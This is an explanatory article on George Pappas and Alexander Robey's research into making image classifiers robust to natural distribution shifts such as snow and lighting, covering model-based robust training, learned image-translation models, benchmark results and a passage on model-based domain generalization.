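# George J. Pappas on the robustness of deep learning to natural distribution shifts

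## What is a natural distribution shift, and why does adversarial training not cover it?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model is trained on and the data it receives in use. Attackers cause some shifts on purpose. Others, arguably more common, have ordinary causes such as snow, fog, a low sun, a worn camera, or differences in how hospital laboratories stain tissue samples. Researchers call these ordinary changes natural variation. George J. Pappas, a control theorist at the University of Pennsylvania, has worked on the problem since about 2020 with Alexander Robey, then his doctoral student; Hamed Hassani, Robey's other supervisor; and several others. When they began, the best-established remedy for fragile classifiers was adversarial training, which addresses a rather different problem.

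### Ordinary training and a sign in the snow

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "no entry". The picture is represented as a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has three numbers per pixel (red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255), or 3,072 in total. The classifiers in this work are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. Their output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network computes one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

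Nobody sets the weights by hand. Engineers collect pictures together with their correct labels and choose a loss, a number that is small when the prediction is good and large when it is bad. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if it is 0.1 the loss is about 2.3. Training then looks for the weights that make the average loss over the collection as small as possible:

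$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(x_j, y_j; w)$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th picture, $y_j$ its label, $w$ the weights and $\ell$ the loss. The computer starts from random weights, works out which way to move each weight to lower the loss on a handful of pictures, moves all the weights a little, and repeats this many thousands of times. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, and it is what most people mean by training.

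ERM works very well on new pictures that resemble the old ones. But the average loss covers only the kinds of pictures in the collection, so low loss on sunny photographs doesn't guarantee low loss on snowy ones. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, illustrate this with a traffic sign photographed on a sunny day and again in a snowstorm. A driver sees the same sign in both photographs, but the network receives two very different rows of numbers, and training has fitted its weights to only one of them. If those weights rely on a saturated red rim or a crisp edge against the sky, the snow may remove that feature.

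Accuracy falls further as the weather worsens. CURE-TSR, a dataset of traffic-sign images, is sorted by condition and severity, with snow running from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a full blizzard). In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) reports results for a network trained in the ordinary way on levels 0 and 1. It labelled 88.0% of signs correctly at level 2, 83.2% at level 3, 72.0% at level 4 and 52.8% at level 5. These are averages over five training runs, so a single bad run is unlikely to explain the decline. The dataset shows the same image at all six levels, which suggests that its makers added the snow with software. Real snow also settles on the sign, dims the light and fogs the lens, so it may well reduce accuracy more than these figures show.

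### Domains, and two ways in which they differ

A domain is one source or condition of data. For example, sunny signs and snowy signs belong to different domains. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images that the thesis uses as its medical example, each hospital is a domain. Robey writes $e$ for a domain, $X^e$ for its pictures and $Y^e$ for their labels, and separates two kinds of difference between domains.

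In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(X^e)$, varies from domain to domain, while the probability of each label given the input, $P(Y^e \mid X^e)$, stays the same. Snow on a stop sign is a covariate shift because the sign is still a stop sign. A change in the dye used to stain cells is also a covariate shift, because the dye doesn't affect whether a cell is cancerous.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label changes. A yellow diamond marks a priority road in much of Europe and a hazard ahead in the United States, so a classifier that has learned the European meaning will misread the American sign even in clear weather. The thesis uses the example of ColoredMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits coloured according to their labels, in which the link between colour and label varies across domains. A network that learns to classify by colour does well until that link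 reverses.

The distinction matters because the two shifts need different remedies. Training a classifier to ignore the weather makes sense against covariate shift. Under concept shift, ignoring part of the image helps only if that part is the misleading one. The yellow diamond has no misleading part, so the network would have to know which country it was in. Real cases can mix the two shifts, and the boundary between them is less clear than the definitions suggest. In a blizzard thick enough to hide the sign, a stop sign and a speed limit sign produce the same white image. Only the snow has changed, but the label no longer follows from the image, so the assumption of a fixed relation between them fails.

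### What adversarial training does

Pappas and his colleagues started from research on robustness that was prompted by a stranger failure. A network that classifies a picture correctly can get it wrong after each pixel is changed by an amount too small for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In the standard illustration, a picture of a panda still looks like a panda to a person, but the network misclassifies it. The changes have to be chosen carefully, since random noise of the same size seldom causes an error.

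Adversarial training answers this by training on the worst case. For each picture it considers every small alteration $\delta$, takes the one that raises the loss most, and asks for weights that do well even so:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,w)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over data drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the alteration, and $\epsilon$ is the largest size allowed. In the most common version, the norm is the largest change to any single number in the picture. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the inner maximum disappears and the formula reduces to ordinary training.

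Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so people approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD finds a direction of change in the pixels that raises the loss, takes a step that way, trims any change that exceeds $\epsilon$, and repeats, perhaps ten times. Training then adjusts the weights on the altered pictures instead of the originals. This makes networks considerably harder to fool with small alterations, but Robey describes a trade-off in which accuracy on clean pictures tends to fall as robustness rises.

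It is also far from mature even against adversarial examples. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who spoke at the CMU Robotics Institute's *VASC Seminar* in November 2020, had examined 13 recently published defences against adversarial examples and found that he could evade all of them. He counted natural and adversarial changes as two kinds of distribution shift and thought the adversarial kind was arguably the hardest. Even so, a network hardened against adversarial changes won't necessarily cope with natural ones such as a change in the weather, and some arithmetic shows why.

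### Why snow is not a small perturbation

For colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a standard choice of $\epsilon$ is 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel on the red rim of the sign has the values (190, 30, 40) in sunshine, and a snowflake in front of it changes them to (240, 240, 245). These values are only illustrative. The three changes are 50, 210 and 205. Adversarial training has prepared the network for changes of up to 8, and the change in the green value alone is about 26 times that limit.

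Adversarial training still does not cover snow when the change is measured over the whole picture. Suppose light snow covers a tenth of the picture, 102 of its 1,024 pixels, and changes each one as above. The distance between the sunny and snowy pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is then about 3,000. The most distant picture that the bound permits, with all 3,072 numbers shifted by the full 8 steps, is only $8\sqrt{3072}\approx 443$ away. Even adding 40 to every value, a change in brightness that a person would barely notice, produces a shift five times the bound.

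The change from a sunny picture to a snowy one can be written as $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the snowy picture minus the sunny one. Adversarial training excludes this $\delta$ because it is larger than the bound $\epsilon$. The obvious response is to raise $\epsilon$ until the bound includes snow.

Raising $\epsilon$ enough to cover snow fails for a different reason. Once $\epsilon$ reaches 128, every pixel value can move to the middle of the scale, so any sign can be turned into the same blank grey square. No classifier can then tell the signs apart, and even the best weights do no better than guessing. The snowflake needed an $\epsilon$ of 210, so a bound loose enough to admit snow also admits the complete removal of the sign. This happens because a norm measures how far pixel values move, regardless of whether the scene is still recognizable. Snow changes pixel values a lot but, up to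 a point, leaves the scene intact.

The measurements mostly support this. Robey and colleagues trained networks on snow-free signs from CURE-TSR and tested them on snowy ones. Accuracy was 52.0% with ordinary training and 53.0% with adversarial training. They made the same comparison for six other shifts: brightness and contrast in house numbers, brightness and contrast in German traffic signs, haze, and rain. Adversarial training did better than ordinary training on three of the seven shifts and worse on four. Its largest gain was 5.7 percentage points, on brighter house numbers, and its largest loss was 6.3 points, in haze.

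The thesis reports slightly better results for adversarial training. In its experiment with graded snow, adversarial training beat ordinary training at every level from 2 to 5, by 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 and 3.3 points. But at level 5 the adversarially trained network still misread 44% of the signs. Training a network to resist small noise probably helps with weather sometimes, as a side effect, but not reliably.

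The three authors' proposed remedy keeps the minimum and the maximum but replaces $x+\delta$ with a model of natural variation, a function that redraws the same scene under other conditions. The worst-case search then runs over amounts of snow instead of small changes to pixels.

### Pappas's part in the work

Pappas came to this from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft and robots stable, and he is interested in what happens after a classifier produces its output. The abstract of *Safe Autonomy with Deep Learning in the Feedback Loop*, a talk he gave in several places, starts from the fact that deep learning had become one of the main ways autonomous robots, including driverless cars, perceive their surroundings. He writes that recent crashes and adversarial attacks had exposed "the brittleness of deep learning perception which then leads to catastrophic decisions".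 A wrong label is more serious in a feedback loop than in a photo album because the car acts on it. His approach borrows from robust control, a branch of control theory in which engineers design for a whole set of possible conditions instead of the single most likely one, and the min-max formula above can be seen as related.

That abstract, which he also used for his keynote *Safe Autonomy with Deep Learning in Feedback Loop* at the 2020 cyber-physical systems conference ICCPS, does not mention weather. He came closer when he announced the first paper on Twitter in May 2020, writing, "Deep learning is fragile to natural nuances such as lighting changes," in a post shared by PennNETS (2020), a university account. He later presented the method as "Model Based Robust Deep Learning" at a workshop, *Robust Deep Learning-Based Control*, with an abstract that opens with the same words as the paper's.

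A project that the US National Science Foundation funded from September 2020 to August 2024 gives the fullest statement of the engineering purpose. Nikolai Matni was lead investigator, and Pappas and Kostas Daniilidis were co-investigators. Matni's project abstract, in *CPS* (short for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software steers physical equipment), compares a rover that defuses bombs in a cave with a racing drone. The rover needs caution above all, while the drone's designer may give up some robustness for a faster lap. Matni lists changes in lighting and weather among the conditions that perception should withstand, and wants the controller to treat the vision system as a noisy sensor with partly known errors.

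Two years into the project, a poster by Matni, Pappas and Daniilidis (2022), in *CPS*, still asked whether machine learning is suitable for safety-critical control loops at all. Their later poster, Matni, Pappas and Daniilidis (2024), in *CPS*, asked this of "current methods", which is a little more hopeful. The grant began four months after the first paper appeared, so it can't have prompted that paper, though their aims clearly overlap. Pappas's priorities seem not to have changed since. In an interview with Scheffler (2025), in *George Pappas Receives IEEE Kirchmayer Award*, he named reliable and safe operation in real-world settings as a key research priority for his group.

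It is harder to say how much of the technical content is Pappas's, and the evidence points mainly to Robey. Each chapter of the thesis opens with a note on who did what. For the 2020 and 2021 papers, both by Robey, Hassani and Pappas, Robey writes that he formulated the problem, proved the results, ran the experiments and wrote the text. The 2023 paper has nine authors, four of whom (Haoze Wu, Teruhiro Tagomori, Robey and Fengjun Yang) share first authorship. For that paper, Robey credits himself with part of the problem formulation and the writing, and with the experiments on generative models and model-based training.

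These notes are Robey's account of his own work, written for his thesis, and they leave out whatever his supervisors contributed in conversation. His acknowledgements attribute the depth of his research chiefly to the mentorship of Hassani and Pappas. This fits what Pappas told Scheffler, that he mentors around the student and not the project, a view he had set out years before in the essay *Mentor the Researcher, Not the Research*, which Lerner (2017) introduced. The motives above are therefore Robey's, while the methods and results are the authors' joint work.

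The first of the three main papers, in 2020, used models of natural variation to train classifiers to withstand changes in weather and lighting. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (NeurIPS 2021) addressed domains that are absent from training. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (SaTML 2023) addressed how to prove that a network is robust to such shifts.

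## Can a classifier be trained against weather and lighting by learning how images change?

Robey and colleagues search for the worst case over a setting $\delta$, which goes into the model of natural variation, $G$, together with the picture. For a picture $x$ with label $y$ and a network with weights $w$, the worst-case loss is:

$$L(x,y;w)=\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(G(x,\delta),\,y;\,w)$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average of $L$ over the data. If $x$ is a stop sign in sunshine, $G(x,\delta)$ is the same sign in snow, and the nuisance parameter $\delta$ sets how the snow looks and how much there is. The nuisance space $\Delta$ is the set of allowed values of $\delta$. The method assumes covariate shift, so $G$ may change the weather but not the meaning of the sign, and the label $y$ stays the same.

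Adversarial training is the special case $G(x,\delta)=x+\delta$, with $\Delta$ the set of perturbations no larger than $\epsilon$. It searches over as many numbers as the picture contains, 3,072 even for a small one, while the learned models require a search over only two numbers for small pictures of digits and eight for larger pictures. The pictures that $G$ can make from $x$ therefore form a low-dimensional surface. They can be far from $x$ in pixel distance, as snowy pictures are, but they don't include the blank grey square that a large $\epsilon$ allows.

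### Where the model of variation comes from

Sometimes a person can write $G$ by hand. For rotation, $G(x,\delta)=R(\delta)x$, where $R(\delta)$ is a rotation matrix and $\delta$ is an angle between 0 and $2\pi$. For the background colour of MNIST, a set of white handwritten digits on black, $\delta$ is a triple of red, green and blue values, and a few lines of code give that colour to every pixel whose original value is 12 or less.

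Nobody has a formula for turning a sunny street into a snowy one, so the authors learn $G$ from two piles of pictures, a domain A without snow and a domain B with it. The pictures need no labels, and the piles need not show the same scene twice. The requirement is statistical. If $\mathbb{P}_A$ and $\mathbb{P}_B$ are the distributions of the two piles, and $\mathbb{P}_\Delta$ is a simple distribution over settings, then feeding random sunny pictures and random settings into $G$ should give pictures distributed like the snowy pile:

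$$\mathbb{P}_B \approx G\,\#\,(\mathbb{P}_A\times\mathbb{P}_\Delta)$$

The symbol $\#$ stands for the distribution of $G$'s outputs. This condition isn't enough by itself, because $G$ must also keep the scene in $x$ fixed. A function that ignored $x$ and returned a random snowy photograph would satisfy the condition, but the label carried over from $x$ would usually be wrong.

To learn how images change, the authors use MUNIT (Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation), a network that other researchers published in 2018. MUNIT has an encoder for each domain, which splits a picture into a content code (roughly, what is in the scene) and a style code (light, weather, colour). A decoder for each domain rebuilds a picture from the two codes. To add snow to a sunny picture, one encodes it, keeps its content code, draws a random style code, and runs both through the snowy domain's decoder.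 The random style code is $\delta$.

Training uses four penalties. The first applies to any difference between a picture and its reconstruction in its own domain. The second and third apply after translation, if re-encoding the translated picture doesn't give back the content code and the style code that went in. The fourth comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish real pictures from translated ones, and it pushes the decoders towards realistic output. The penalty on content codes does much to keep a sign recognisable, but it doesn't use labels, so a generator could still turn a 30 limit into an 80.

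MUNIT draws its style codes from a bell curve, but Robey and colleagues restrict each number in $\delta$ to between −1 and 1. Since $\delta$ has eight numbers, only about 5% of the bell-curve draws fall within those limits, so the "worst case" in the formula may leave out much of the harsher weather that the generator could produce.

### Three approximations to the worst case

The exact inner maximum is out of reach here too, and the paper has three substitutes for it:

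- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws $k$ random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) starts from $\delta=0$ and runs the gradient search of adversarial training for $k$ steps, over settings instead of pixels. It needs a $G$ that one can differentiate.
- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) drops the worst case altogether and trains on all $k$ random settings.

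All three add the loss on the unaltered pictures with equal weight. The authors normally set $k$ to 10 for MRT and MAT and to 3 for MDA.

Suppose that in one step of MRT, the batch holds two signs and $k$ is 3. In each draw, each sign gets its own random setting.

| | Loss on stop sign | Loss on no-entry sign | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Draw 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Draw 3 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

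MRT keeps draw 2, which has the largest sum. If the losses on the two clean pictures are 0.1 and 0.2, the total is 2.3, and the computer adjusts the weights to lower it. The next batch gets new draws.

The paper's prose describes searching for the worst setting for each picture, which in this example would give 1.4 and 1.5, or 2.9 in total. Its pseudocode compares sums over the batch, as above. The difference matters for a typical batch of 64 pictures, because easy and hard draws mostly cancel out. If the losses are independent and roughly normally distributed, the hardest of ten batch draws is only about 0.2 standard deviations per picture harder than average, compared with about 1.5 for a picture-by-picture search. So MRT, as written in the pseudocode, is probably not far from training on random weather. That would fit the results, since MRT and MDA never differ by more than 3 points in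 the 16 comparisons that include all three algorithms.

They also report that random sampling gave more robustness than gradient search for almost all sources of variation, the reverse of what researchers find with small pixel perturbations. Their tables show a less consistent advantage. The better of MRT and MDA beat MAT in ten of the 16 comparisons, tied once and lost five times, and taking the better of two methods favors sampling. More gradient steps didn't help MAT either. On a shift from dark to bright house numbers, its accuracy was 81.9% with one step and 75.7% with ten. They suggest that a longer search finds harder conditions. It may also find settings at which the generator produces poor images, which the classifier then trains on.

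The ranking deserves little weight in any case, because two runs of one method differ about as much as most methods differ from each other. On that same shift with $k=10$, MRT scores 82.6% in the test of $k$ but 70.9% in the main comparison, and MAT scores 75.7% in the first and 52.2% in the second.

### Worse weather than the training data contains

The most convincing experiment uses CURE-TSR, the collection of traffic signs that Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *CURE-TSR*, introduced at Georgia Tech. Robey and colleagues learned $G$ from unlabelled pictures at severity levels 0 and 2. They then trained a small network with MRT on labelled pictures from level 0 alone and tested it at levels 3 to 5. The rival networks, one with ordinary training (ERM) and one with adversarial training, had labels for level 2 as well. Accuracy at level 5, in per cent, was:

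| Condition | ERM | Adversarial training | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Decolourisation | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

MRT scores highest in every row despite having fewer labels. Its margins are often small at level 3 (88.0% against 86.5% for ERM in snow, and 83.9% against 83.8% for adversarial training in haze), but they grow as conditions worsen. This is useful because blizzards are harder to photograph than light snow.

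The paper confirms, though, that the weather in CURE-TSR was made by software. So $G$ learned to imitate a snow filter at level 2, and the test applied the same filter at level 5. The paper uses real photographs only to test lighting. Pappas and his coauthors sorted pictures of house numbers and German traffic signs by average pixel value and by contrast, then trained on one end of the range and tested on the other. When they trained on dark house numbers and tested on bright ones, accuracy was 30.5% with ERM and 70.9% with MRT. When they trained on low-contrast German signs and tested on high-contrast ones, it was 44.5% with ERM and 69.4% with MDA. These are large gains on naturally occurring variation, so the method doesn't work only on filters, but whether it would cope with real snow is still open.

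The real-photograph tests also include ADDA, a domain adaptation method that adjusts the classifier using unlabelled pictures from the new conditions. ADDA did worse than plain ERM on six of seven shifts, including 16.1% against 52.0% in snow, so outperforming it here is weak evidence that a method works well.

### Reusing and combining models

Because $G$ is separate from the classifier, one can learn it on one dataset and use it on another. A model that learned from MNIST digits to turn blue backgrounds red raised accuracy on handwritten Japanese characters from 47.9% to 89.3%. A brightness model learned on German signs raised accuracy on CURE-TSR from 47.6% to 73.0%.

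Models of weather transferred less well between datasets. On snowy CURE-TSR signs, MDA reached 62.2% with a snow model learned on ImageNet pictures and 74.5% with one learned on CURE-TSR itself, against 52.0% for ERM. The ImageNet snow model gave a bit under half the gain of the CURE-TSR one, which is still useful for somebody who has no snowy pictures of the signs.

Pappas and his coauthors also combined models of two shifts by feeding the output of one $G$ into another. They trained on the result, then tested on images with both shifts at once. MDA was more accurate than ERM in all five pairings, by between 5 and 36 percentage points. The largest gain, from 13.6% to 49.9%, came on house numbers that were brighter and had lower contrast. On ImageNet images with fog and low contrast, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 23.2%, but the classifier still got more than three quarters of them wrong.

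The results depend on the quality of the generator. To test how much, the researchers saved copies of one MUNIT model after 10, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 training steps and trained classifiers five times with each copy. The 10-step copy produced noise, and the classifier trained with it was about as accurate as one trained with ERM. Accuracy rose as the generator improved, so not just any random distortion would work as well. The test doesn't show how good a generator has to be, and the researchers acknowledge that a learned model isn't guaranteed to reflect real conditions.

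### Up to 30 percentage points?

The abstract's boldest claim is that the algorithms improve on baseline methods "by up to 30 percentage points in top-1 accuracy" on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test pictures with effects such as fog and frost added by software. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures whose highest-scoring label is correct.

The authors learned each $G$ from ten ImageNet classes and their corrupted versions, then trained and tested classifiers on fifty other classes. This is a demanding design, since $G$ never saw the kinds of object it had to alter. They compared MDA with ERM and with AugMix, which distorts training pictures with hand-written operations:

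| Corruption | ERM | AugMix | MDA | Gain of MDA over ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 20.9 | 1.10 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Contrast | 41.1 | 0.72 | 50.0 | 8.9 |
| Brightness | 26.9 | 0.56 | 53.0 | 26.1 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 29.1 | 24.6 | 15.9 |
| Frost | 16.3 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 19.7 |

The largest gain over ERM is 26.1 points and the average is about 16. Gains of 30 points or more appear only against AugMix, on snow, contrast and brightness, where AugMix scores below the 2% expected from random guessing among fifty classes. AugMix doesn't use $G$, so presumably the same network reached 29% on fog and frost, which makes its 0.56% on brightness even harder to believe. A fault in the training or scoring seems more likely than a real weakness in AugMix. On fog, where AugMix evidently worked, it beat MDA by 4.5 points.

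AugMix's published results support the same conclusion. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) sends each picture through three short chains of random operations, such as rotation and posterisation (a cut in the number of colour levels), and blends the results with the original. A second loss term penalises differences between the network's predictions on the original and on two blended versions. AugMix had lower error than standard training on all five of these corruptions, using a ResNet-50, as in the table above, but with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scores below are errors relative to those of an older network, AlexNet, which are set to 100. Lower is better, and the scores can't be converted into the accuracies above.

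| | Snow | Contrast | Brightness | Fog | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 86 | 79 | 65 | 75 | 81 |
| AugMix | 75 | 58 | 58 | 67 | 72 |

Robey and colleagues ran the public AugMix code with its default settings on a twentieth of the classes. Some loss of performance would not be surprising under those conditions, but a fall below chance is.

The comparison is also uneven by design, because each $G$ had learned from examples of the same corruption used in the test. MDA is meant for people who know what kind of change to expect and have images of it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted robustness to unforeseen corruptions, so they removed brightness, contrast and similar operations from their list to keep the test new to the network.

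The ImageNet-C experiment supports a gain of 9 to 26 points over ordinary training, but it provides almost no evidence about how MDA compares with AugMix. Robey's thesis includes a version of this work, and its list of tables shows no ImageNet-C results, though that may only be because the chapter follows an earlier draft.

### Outside tests

Robey and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at a workshop on uncertainty and robustness at ICML 2021, a large machine-learning conference. The bibliography dblp lists the 2020 text as a preprint. It doesn't seem to have appeared at a main conference, so there are apparently no public reviews, and independent experiments matter more than usual.

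The most direct tests come from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift (Student Abstract)*, a short paper at the AAAI conference, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres (2024) trained ten kinds of classifier on dark house numbers and tested them on bright ones. Ordinary training reached 44.3% accuracy and adversarial training 50.7%. MDA reached 78.4%, MRT 79.8% and MAT 80.3%, which confirms the main claim of the 2020 paper. But AugMix did better, at 82.6%, and a plain random brightness change reached 77.7%.

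That test favoured AugMix, since the same brightness function from a software library produced both its training pictures and the test pictures. Still, the result suggests that you may not need to learn a change if you can write it down. MAT did have the lowest calibration error, 5.5% against 7.8% for AugMix. Calibration error measures the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right, which matters when a controller has to decide whether to trust a label. The three authors found no clear winner.

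Weather is harder to specify by hand, and the learned models did better on it. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained on clean CURE-TSR signs and tested in snow and rain. In the heaviest snow, all three model-based methods reached about 76%, while ordinary training fell below 70% and AugMix to about 55%. In the heaviest rain, training with generated rain at severity 5 brought MDA to 59.2% and MRT to 59.5%, barely above the 57.9% of ordinary training, while MAT reached 62.8%. Training with milder generated rain, at severity 2, raised MDA to 66.1% and MAT to 70.2% on the same test, possibly because heavy generated rain hides the sign and leaves little to learn from.

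AugMix did very badly in this test, scoring 29.7% in the heaviest rain. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had left out its consistency loss, which put it at a disadvantage. But when Hendrycks and colleagues left out that loss in their experiments on small photographs, the error rose only from 11.2% to 13.1%. So AugMix may really be weak on weather in small pictures of signs, though this doesn't make the below-chance scores on ImageNet-C any more credible.

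The 2026 paper also compared gradient search (MAT) with random search (MDA). MAT did significantly better on rain accuracy, but the other three comparisons showed no significant difference. MAT needed ten gradient steps through the generator for every batch, while MDA needed a single random draw. MDA looks like the sensible default for most purposes.

### Why not leave it to the classifier?

A large enough dataset already contains signs in many kinds of light, so a network might learn to ignore lighting on common signs and then do the same on rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, including Robey, Pappas, Hassani and Chelsea Finn of Stanford, tested this in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (2022).

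They took Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and made 30 lopsided training sets in which the largest class had 4,828 examples and the smallest had 5. In different versions they rotated every character at random, varied its background, or thickened and thinned its strokes. They then measured how much a trained network's predictions moved when they applied the same kind of change to new pictures:

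$$\text{eKLD}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\hat{P}_w(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat{P}_w(\cdot\mid x')\right)\right]$$

Here $x'$ is an altered version of $x$, $\hat{P}_w(\cdot\mid x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network gives to the labels, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two of these lists differ. A score of zero means complete invariance. For all three kinds of change, the score got worse as classes got smaller. A network that had learned to ignore rotation in common characters still changed its predictions when rare ones were rotated. Showing the network rare classes more often helped only partly, since it repeats the same few pictures without adding variation.

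This is a good argument for keeping $G$ apart from the classifier. Zhou and colleagues trained a modified MUNIT on each whole dataset without class labels, and used it to vary the pictures in small classes. On a set of German traffic signs with uneven class sizes, accuracy averaged equally over classes rose from 64.5% to 75.2%, and from 77.3% to 81.4% with a stronger loss function. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it rose only from 41.0% to 42.7%, while RandAugment, another collection of hand-written distortions, reached 45.5%. On iNaturalist, which has 8,142 species, the generator didn't improve accuracy. The team suspects that it couldn't preserve the fine differences between so many classes. Generated pictures also tended to lower accuracy on the large classes, which already had enough real variation. Although rotation is one of the easiest changes to write down,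 the team knew of no work in which a MUNIT-like network had learned it.

Image generators have improved a great deal since MUNIT, and most are now diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise step by step. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) is one attempt to use them in robust training. Another approach uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the model removes noise from a picture under each possible label, and the label that gives the best result is the prediction. With default settings, this method achieved state-of-the-art accuracy under distribution shift on several datasets, including the Camelyon tissue images. Each model took about three days on one graphics card.

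*CNS-Bench* (2025) gives reason for caution, because it found that a diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet was less robust than ordinary classifiers to snow and to a cartoon style. It also found that pre-training, which needs no model of the weather, improved robustness when it used more labelled pictures. Self-supervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from pictures without labels, improved it further for the same data and model size.

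## Can the same idea work on a domain never seen in training?

To learn $G$, the 2020 methods needed pictures of the new conditions, even if only unlabelled ones. A hospital that wants a tumour detector can't always supply pictures in advance. In domain generalisation, one trains on several domains, say three hospitals, and hopes for good results in another that contributed nothing to training. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, a poster at the NeurIPS conference, write the aim as a worst case over domains:

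$$\min_{f}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all domains where it might be used. The training domains are only a small part of that set, so nobody can compute the maximum. Without some limit on how domains may differ, the problem has no useful solution, since an unseen domain could reverse every label.

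Earlier attempts had been discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), pointed out that scores in the field were hard to compare because papers had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing settings. They built a common testbed, DomainBed, and found that well-tuned ERM was competitive with the specialised methods. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) lists later DomainBed results for nine methods, whose average accuracy over five datasets ranges only from 60.9% to 64.6%. ERM, at 63.3%, beats four of the other eight.

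Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. One can't tune the settings on the test domain, because by definition no data from it is available, and the choice of rule can change which method performs best.

### From a worst case to a constraint

Robey, Pappas and Hassani limit the problem with two assumptions. First, they assume that $G$ accounts for all change in the pictures between domains, so the pictures in domain $e$ are distributed like $G(X,e)$, where $X$ is an underlying picture that nobody observes directly. Second, they assume covariate shift, meaning that labels don't depend on the domain.

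Under these assumptions, $G(X,e)$ can stand in for $X^e$ and $Y$ for $Y^e$, and the problem becomes:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(G(X,e)),Y)\right]$$

This is close to the 2020 formula, except that the maximum now picks one domain for all pictures instead of a separate setting for each.

Now suppose we consider only classifiers with G-invariance, which means that $f(G(x,e))=f(x)$ for every domain $e$ and practically every picture $x$. Such a classifier has the same loss in every domain. The maximum then has nothing left to choose between, and an ordinary average with a constraint remains:

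$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(x,e))=f(x)\ \text{ for all } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$$

The two problems are equivalent only among G-invariant classifiers, and requiring G-invariance can reduce accuracy. Suppose one hospital's scanner cuts off the left half of every slide and another's cuts off the right half, and each half gives only partial evidence of cancer. A good classifier would use whichever half it had, so it would sometimes give different answers for the two halves of the same slide, which G-invariance forbids. The restriction probably reduces accuracy much less for stain colour, which carries little information about cancer.

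### How the algorithm enforces the constraint

Exact equality is too strict for a neural network, so the authors allow a small margin $\gamma$. They require that

$$L^e(f)=\mathbb{E}\left[d\big(f(X),f(G(X,e))\big)\right]\le\gamma$$

in every domain, where $d$ measures how far apart two lists of label probabilities are. In the experiments $d$ is the KL divergence, the measure that Zhou and colleagues used to test invariance. With $\gamma=0$ the constraint is the strict one again.

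Gradient descent doesn't handle constraints well, so they move to what optimisation theory calls the dual problem. Each of the $m$ training domains gets a multiplier $\lambda(e)\ge 0$, which works like a price on breaking the constraint there:

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_{w}\ \ R(w)+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e}\lambda(e)\left[L^e(w)-\gamma\right]$$

$R(w)$ is the ordinary average loss of a network with weights $w$. If the network breaks the constraint, the bracket is positive, and the maximisation raises the multiplier until inconsistency adds more to the objective than it takes off the average loss. If the network satisfies the constraint with room to spare, the multiplier falls.

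The practical algorithm, called MBDG after the paper's title, uses a single multiplier for all domains and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled training pictures and pass each through $G$ with a random setting.
2. Compute the average loss on the original pictures, and the average divergence between the predictions on the originals and on the altered copies.
3. Move the weights one step to lower the loss plus $\lambda$ times the divergence.
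4. Add $\eta\,(\text{divergence}-\gamma)$ to $\lambda$, and set $\lambda$ to zero if the result is negative.

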